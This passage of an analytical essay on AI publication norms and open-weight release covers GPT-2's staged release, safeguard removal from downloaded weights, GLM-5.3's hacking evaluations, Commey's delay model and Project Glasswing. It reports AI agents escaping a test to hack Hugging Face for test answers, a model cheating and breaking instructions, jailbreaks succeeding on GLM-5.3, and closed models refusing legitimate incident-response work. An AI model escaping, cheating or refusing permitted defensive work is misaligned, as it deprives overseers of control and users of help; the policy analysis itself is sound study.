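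Later work weakened that last argument. OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and it consistently outperformed a detector of similar capacity built from GPT-2. Defenders may therefore not need a powerful generator's weights, though they still need samples of its writing to train on. The Grover team also found that articles that had passed its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could use it to select them.

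Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, then replicated the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it, as they and their colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the students collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended. They adapted Grover's code and reused most of its settings. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing power. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they argued that many other people could do the same.

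The Brown team's replication of GPT-2 showed that withholding the weights would not work for long. But the team also depended on OpenAI's published method, Grover's code and Google's machines, which puts it in the Goldilocks zone. The Grover team's openness had made OpenAI's caution less effective. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. His decision made little difference once the Brown version was available.

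OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and accepted that secrecy no longer worked. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month. The knowledge also kept getting cheaper to use. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch took 90 minutes and about $20, according to Willison (2024).

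The lack of visible misuse does not show whether OpenAI was right to wait. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to justify the delay, or the delay may have helped people prepare. Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's report on the release, later became more cautious about predicting misuse. Willison quotes him warning in 2024 against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark said that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. Ovadya and Whittlestone had used the same image to describe access to technology, so both openness and restriction can be hard to reverse.

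Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging a whole line of research, not just the latest model. Critics had said GPT-2 was no use for propaganda because its writing was hard to control, but by the end of 2019 Grover and Salesforce's CTRL model were already more controllable.

### Where the software analogy fails

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from computer security. Gokaslan, for example, criticised OpenAI for delaying release much longer than the month or so that security researchers often wait before publishing a flaw. But a month makes sense for software because a programmer can usually write a patch in that time.

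Many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with each other, which is harder to change than software. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The scam worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software patch can't fix. Warning people to be suspicious may also make them distrust genuine calls and news.

It is also unclear whom to warn. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but nobody is responsible for fixing the fact that realistic fake video fools people. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, suggests in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* that researchers tell people who work on detecting fakes. But anyone can claim to do such work, and checking those claims takes time. Partnership on AI adds that even looking for the right people might reveal the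 danger.

Detection is a weaker defence than a patch. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, in tests where half the samples were machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million comments, of which 1% are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine comments, so about 84% of the comments it flags will be genuine. Platforms can reduce this problem by considering other evidence, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

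Some AI weaknesses resemble software flaws. If a researcher finds a way to trick a hosted chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, the developer can change the service for everyone. The developer can't do this for other people's copies of an open-weight model, and those users can also remove the safeguards. The security argument for publishing is therefore stronger for flaws in hosted systems than for methods of producing convincing fakes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument about social weaknesses supports this for fraud and propaganda, but they did not measure the fraction.

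AI tools that find and patch software flaws have since changed the comparison. They help defenders patch faster, but attackers can find the same flaws with similar tools, including open-weight models only months behind the closed ones, so keeping a flaw secret achieves less. A patch also reveals the flaw it repairs, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, and AI helps them do this faster.

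These changes strengthen the case for telling a software maker about a flaw immediately and weaken the case for a long delay before publication. The slowest step may now be installing the patch. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital machine that nobody can update without interrupting treatment is hard to fix quickly, as a master-keyed lock is. Faster patching also doesn't protect someone who receives a call in a relative's cloned voice.

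### Publication norms for AI

Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted researchers to consider options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They listed options for what to release, when and to whom. For instance, a researcher could share only the general idea, or wait until someone else has replicated the work.

Such choices have limits. Two harmless papers may be dangerous in combination, and a field can reach a dangerous result through many small steps, none of which seems worth withholding. Ovadya and Whittlestone also recognised the "defector problem", in which one group ignores an agreement and gains an advantage over those that keep it.

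Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, argued that the field also needed to settle who makes decisions about publishing research, how they make them, and who funds the process. Established institutions could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep discoveries for themselves. One model Whittlestone and Ovadya used was biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk.

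Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended that researchers report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and routinely discuss such consequences. It also recommended that research leaders review risks earlier and praise staff who identify them, and that conferences and journals consider likely consequences in peer review and send risky papers to a separate review.

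Partnership on AI also suggested that researchers could delay a paper without losing credit by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but researchers can later use it to prove that the paper existed when they published the hash. Journals had protected wartime physicists' credit by recording the date they received a paper, as they did with Turner's.

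Some organisations tried parts of this. Solaiman and colleagues report that Salesforce used a process built on Partnership on AI's early work when it decided to publish CTRL. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The next year it replaced this requirement with a checklist that included societal impact. Both NeurIPS measures came before the six recommendations, so they show the field moving in the same direction rather than following the advice.

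The more ambitious proposals have made less progress. AI research has no outside body like those that set biosafety levels. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its 2023 policy on biosafety levels, but it wrote the rules itself and applied them to its own models. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it, but this review was also internal.

Internal review can serve other purposes. Partnership on AI warned that a company might use responsible publication as a cover for protecting its intellectual property. Google DeepMind later began delaying some papers by six months, reportedly because of competition. Conferences have little influence over such decisions, because a company can keep its work secret by not submitting a paper, or release a model online without peer review.

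## What control does a developer lose when model weights are public?

Developers often learn how people misuse a model only after its release. They can respond if the model runs on their own servers, but they have very few ways to do so once people have downloaded the weights.

### What a host can do

| Control | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
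| Watch use | Can screen requests and investigate patterns of abuse | Sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Block a user | Can close the account | Has no account to close |
| Improve safeguards | Can change them for every user at once | Can publish a new version, which people may ignore |
| Label the output | Can mark everything the model produces as machine-made | Cannot make users keep the label |
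| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can delete its own copy, but not anyone else's |

AISI says the loss of these controls is permanent. The institute sells no models and is not hostile to open weights, which some of its own safety research requires. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by only months, so a dangerous ability that a company can control today may appear within a year in an open model that no one can control.

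Hosting gives a developer only partial control. A host sees requests and answers but not what customers do with the answers, and someone it has banned can return under a false name. Tse and colleagues add that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safety training. The host's advantage is that it can notice such failures and fix them for everybody.

Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and anyone running downloaded weights can leave them out. Others are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Retraining can remove these, often with little effort. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Whoever does this can also post the altered copy for others to use.

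Safeguards can also obstruct honest users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because questions about it triggered closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes weights has to consider what the model could do without its safeguards. To test this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. The retrained model fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields.

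Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test, which covered troubleshooting and practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, but would not advance it substantially.

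OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but its method was much stricter than testing the model with its safeguards in place. The comparison with other open models is less comforting, since gpt-oss added little partly because those models were already so capable. On the troubleshooting test, the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A written test leaves out the laboratory work that a real attack would require.

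A worst-case test can still underestimate the worst case. OpenAI's team had limited time, but other people can keep trying for as long as copies exist, using methods that did not exist in 2025. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing the safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones.

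### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks.

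Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It would offer the most sensitive security functions only to verified users, though it can't verify people who download the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not entirely disinterested.

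Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but given only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks without human help.

Vonk reports that on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, of 100 tasks with other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, both scored zero on the second test. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

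An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour on the work personally. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that releasing GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that the model could also help defenders.

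Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so outside tests are useful here. Several support its view of the model's ability:

- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** had already called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking, on 17 September.
- **Epoch AI** also ranked it first among open-weight models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.
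- **Japan's AI Safety Institute** found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.
- **Irregular,** a company that tests AI security, saw it succeed at attacks with several stages. In separate tests it broke its instructions, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports.

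There is less outside evidence about the safeguards. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's performance on safeguards and security to be mixed. Anthropic's figure of 64–100% may also matter less than it seems, because it measures how easily someone can trick the model as released, while a determined attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

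The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance, so the two performed about equally on these tests. But other closed models had moved ahead since April. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, the best closed models achieved the most severe kind of attack about 20 times on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested in August that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had never achieved a complete attack. Kimi K3 did get partway, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's results. This was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but it is no longer a good guide to open models in general, because GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in Anthropic's tests.

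Z.ai's position is closer to Anthropic's than their dispute suggests. In the framework they wrote with Concordia AI, Z.ai's staff accept that developers can't monitor published models and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. They defend openness by pointing to its benefits, including for security teams, which can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines without depending on a few closed providers. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this point.

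### The cost of running a large model

Tse and colleagues argue that hardware limits who can misuse the largest open models, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, for example, cost at least $200,000, more than a lone fraudster is likely to spend.

The obstacle is smaller for people who rent machines, and Vonk's figure of $1,200 suggests that removing safeguards can cost far less than full fine-tuning. Most people who want an altered model also don't need to alter it themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have removed them.

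People who download the weights still need hardware to run the model. If they rent it from a hosting company, that company can monitor them and refuse service, much as the original developer could have done. Tse and colleagues therefore want hosting platforms and businesses that deploy open models to take over some of the monitoring and identity checks. These checks would not cover anyone with enough hardware of their own, including most governments. The need for hardware also becomes less of a constraint as smaller models gain abilities that once required large ones.

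### Accidents

People who mean no harm can also make an open model less safe. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its letters to patients to match their style. The model might also become more willing to recommend a dangerous dose, and the clinic would be unlikely to notice unless it repeated the safety tests.

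Flaws in the original model can also spread to everything people build from it. An undiscovered flaw in one of Alibaba's widely used Qwen models, for example, could affect many products, and a correction would reach only those whose developers chose to install it.

Accidents should be easier to prevent than misuse, because the people involved want the safeguards to work. An attacker would switch off a program that screens the model's answers, but the clinic would probably keep it. Tse and colleagues recommend publishing such programs with the weights. They also advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training data, training methods or tools.

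### Safeguards that might survive

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so a developer could remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to exclude text related to biological threats. They then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated subjects.

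Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in a request or lets it look up. Researchers also do not know exactly which texts produce which abilities. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were about one-sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

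Filtering training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses without making a model much worse at most of its work. But programmers want a model that can find flaws in their code, and the same skill helps an attacker. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 more in this skill, so filtering out the relevant data would have worked against one of its aims.

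Other researchers try to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge. *Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make removing the safeguards nearly as expensive as training a new model, but results so far are disappointing. A related technique, *unlearning*, is meant to make a model forget a subject, but Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Researchers have defeated leading versions by retraining on as few as ten examples.

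Defences also look stronger than they are when their inventors test them against too few attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent preprint in which no current approach withstood every attack.

The research company AE Studio and Anthropic have studied modular training, which combines some advantages of filtering and later safeguards. The developer tries to confine selected abilities to a separate part of the model, then leaves that part out of the public release. The developer could keep the complete model for vetted users without a second training run. Whether this works depends on how cleanly the abilities separate. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated the approach only at small scale.

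A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on authorised hardware. Nobody has demonstrated this for the largest models, and it would take away much of the independence that makes people want open weights.

### When to publish the weights

The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai gives developers a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to publish. It sets stricter triggers for open release than for hosting, even though Z.ai has a commercial interest in keeping open release acceptable.

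Tse and colleagues would judge a hosted model with its safeguards and monitoring in place, but an open model by the most dangerous abilities a well-resourced group could get out of it by retraining. A model acceptable as a hosted service may therefore be too dangerous to publish. They also want a wider safety margin for open models, because more people can use them in more places and the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

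The framework weighs this exposure against society's ability to withstand harm, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It then assigns each model to a zone:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model maliciously.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages.
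- **Red:** the developer suspends release.

This scheme relies on "holistic judgment" instead of numerical limits, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because Z.ai gave vetted security partners access before publishing the weights. But the weights are now public, which the framework recommends only for green models. If Anthropic's results are right, a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards seems unlikely to count as green. However, Z.ai released the model about three months before the framework appeared, so its next release will be a fairer test.

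Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, out of the risks they analyse because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely than keeping them closed does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with their view, since the agents that escaped belonged to a closed developer.

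However, the ability to stop a model matters as much as the chance that it will misbehave, and nobody can recall published weights. Tse and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their discussion of accidents, where they list the ability to game monitoring among the flaws that can spread from an open model to its derivatives. That seems a good enough reason to include loss of control, even without evidence of it from a real incident.

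## Who is delayed when a model is withheld or released in stages?

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something equivalent elsewhere. An intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the hosted version or wait for a rival's release. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can probably only wait. Withholding a model to protect the public may therefore delay the volunteer longer than the intelligence service.

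### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and information. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it. The analyst describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then works out how great the danger is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models increase the danger and how easily the defences could be adapted, and finally states the remaining assumptions.

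Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies and found that six had left some of these steps incomplete. For instance, researchers might show that a chatbot gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether a web search would turn up the same facts.

Using the steps, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be substantial for fake sexual images but low for finding flaws in software. People could already fake sexual images of others with Photoshop, but open image models let them do it without any skill, on an ordinary laptop, and many had done so. Attackers looking for software flaws already had automated tools, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model instead.

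That second judgement is now outdated. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on stronger models not changing the balance between attackers and defenders much. By September 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built complete attacks on Google's Chrome browser in Anthropic's tests. The method is still sound, but someone has to repeat the analysis for each new model.

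Comparing each release with the last can also hide a gradual rise in risk, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likened to boiling a frog. If every release adds 5% to the existing risk, each one looks minor, yet the risk doubles after 15 releases. This objection applies to OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. The report's remedy is to set a limit on tolerable risk first and measure each addition against it. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not a complete rule for release, since it does not weigh the benefits of publishing or the drawbacks of withholding.

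### How long each group would wait

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calculates delay, one part of marginal risk, separately for sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders. In this mathematical model, a laboratory has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, each group finds an adequate substitute after a random length of time.

Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Rates for independent routes add, so an attacker with a rate of 0.15 for theft, 0.30 for distillation and 0.50 for a rival's release would have a total rate of 0.95.

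The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so the expected capability that release adds by time t is:

q · e^(−λt)

Here q is the model's usefulness to a given group. If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders (q = 1 for both), then after one year release has added about 0.39 (e^(−0.95)) for attackers and 0.50 (e^(−0.70)) for defenders. Defenders gain more because they would have been more likely to lack the model without the release.

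Other inputs can reverse this result, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Case, after one year | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful to both | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Usefulness of 1.10 to attackers, 0.95 to defenders | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Equally useful, but defenders find substitutes faster | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
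| Five times as useful to attackers | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The second row uses Commey's baseline values for usefulness, which leave defenders only slightly ahead. With those values, attackers gain more from release than defenders do throughout the first seven months. Two people could therefore put the same numbers into the formula and disagree about who benefits if one is worried about the next six months and the other about the next three years.

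The formula also assumes that everyone can use the weights on the day of release. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which rules out a small hospital but not a government. When Commey added delays between release and use to the baseline case, publishing immediately was better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders began using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

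### People with no substitute

A third group is opportunists, such as a teenager with a grudge or a small-time fraudster, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never steal or distil one. Their rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so the exponential factor is close to e⁰, or 1, and release gives them almost the whole capability.

How much this matters depends on how much harm opportunists do with the capability. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's, and a tenth as much harm in an opportunist's. After a year, release has added 0.50 units of protection and 0.49 units of harm, with 0.39 from sophisticated attackers and 0.10 from opportunists. If opportunists do a fifth as much harm instead of a tenth, the total harm rises to 0.59 units, which exceeds the protection added.

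Commey counts the inability to recall the weights as a one-off loss, separate from both sums. If that loss is large enough, or if there is enough opportunistic misuse, controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth including, because opportunists may not know how to remove them. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. The 62% figure may be too optimistic, since opportunists can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the safeguards.

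The argument for release is strongest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then does not delay that state, and it leaves defenders without a tool they could have used. Withholding can still be right, but only to prevent misuse by others or to avoid permanently giving up control of the model.

### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders and publish it later. This resembles coordinated disclosure in computer security, and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was partly meant to buy the same kind of time. In Commey's model, the head start works only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability is:

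μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, λS is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The first part is the chance that the defenders would deploy protection before attackers find a substitute if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the head start.

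If defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers work at the baseline rate of 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds with a probability of about 0.70. If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λS = 4), the probability is about 0.11. A longer head start would hardly help these slow defenders. Attackers usually finish first, so this probability could never exceed one in nine.

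Very short head starts are rarely enough, even when defenders are fast. At the fast-case rates, a two-week delay like the one Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3 would be enough about 9% of the time.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits over time and subtracting the harm and any permanent losses. The calculation assumes that doubling attackers' lead over defenders more than doubles the harm. With the baseline inputs, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards, which scores slightly better than publishing with safeguards immediately. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows.

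Commey also ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | High misuse, but broad access is valuable for defence |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and attackers slow to find substitutes |
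| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse for safeguards to prevent |

These shares only count combinations within ranges that Commey chose to illustrate the arguments, so 43.6% is not the probability that publishing with safeguards is right. They also change a great deal when the ranges do. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where open weights with safeguards was best in 33.4%.

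Although the paper's title is about delay, its results depend more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find another model. The share for controlled access was 25.3% in the quarter of the range where these attackers were slowest and 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. It was 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

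Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute, how many people would misuse a model only if it were public, and how quickly access leads to working protection. The British estimate that open models are four to seven months behind in hacking compares only the models' release dates. A particular criminal group or hospital may take much more or less time to put a model to use.

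### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Under *structured access*, people use or study a system through channels the developer controls and never receive the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) credits the idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who wanted developers to be able to enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. Structured access includes both ordinary paid APIs and services open to only a few dozen organisations.

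Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the arrangement on 7 April. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

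This was an attempt to give defenders a head start, though Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights afterwards. Its success depended on how quickly defenders could fix the flaws the model found. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

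Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, did not keep up. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them by then, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but the real time is probably longer, because an average of completed patches leaves out every flaw still waiting for one.

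The totals for flaws of every severity show how the backlog grew:

| Date | Reported to open-source projects | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. In Commey's terms, the deployment rate is at most about 1.1 a year. If attackers work at the baseline rate, the chance that a one-year head start succeeds then falls from 0.70 to about 0.47.

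This calculation is rough. Anthropic may not know about every patch, and it sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, so some of the flaws may not be real. On the other hand, a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not count installations.

The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. His criticism of the low number of patches was fair, but his claim about the model is harder to accept, since British government testers found it was the first model to complete both of their simulated network attacks. The secrecy was partly unavoidable, because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. Anthropic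 has since published details of many flaws whose disclosure period has ended, along with cryptographic hashes that will let outsiders check later disclosures.

The choice of partners also limited the benefit. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. About 200 organisations then had the most advanced tools, though the company said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

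Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, was available to download by September, so the partners' advantage over anyone able to run a large model lasted roughly five months. Mozilla made good use of Mythos Preview in that time, but many volunteers never had access to it and received only a queue of bug reports.

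Restricted access also brings in revenue, whether or not it gives defenders useful time. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Commey points out that a company may restrict too much if it earns money from restriction and isn't harmed when defenders are excluded. Companies may also publish weights too readily when doing so wins them customers and other people suffer the misuse. Evidence such as the number of patches installed is therefore a better test of whether a head start helps defenders than the developer's enthusiasm for it.

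### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, is a rare public example of a defender who needed a capable model immediately. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July, looking for the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

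They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

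Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours when it would normally have taken days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

The episode supports the idea that restrictions can delay defenders more than attackers. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its models for the test, while Hugging Face could use only models with safeguards on. GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before, so if the attack had happened in May, Hugging Face would have had to rely on an older open model or do more of the work by hand.

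This is still only one case, and Hugging Face is not a neutral source, because its business is hosting open models. Commey notes that nobody compared the models on the same evidence or measured how often the closed ones refused. Few victims have the hardware and staff to run a model as large as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

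Closed developers could also solve much of the problem without publishing anything. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a provider lifts some restrictions for identified investigators, keeps a record that the investigators can't alter and reviews their work afterwards. Anthropic moved in this direction on 6 October, when it expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals its most capable models with less blocking. Applicants can choose among three tiers of access. The programme will help companies approved before an attack more than those that have to apply during one.

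### Tiered access

Özcan and colleagues propose turning such arrangements into a general system, in which developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They observe that the industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Toh and Jain classify access by what people want to do, and would have an independent body assign the tiers instead of leaving it to developers:

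- **Learning.** Anyone can use these deliberately limited models, anonymously if they like, and the weights can be open.
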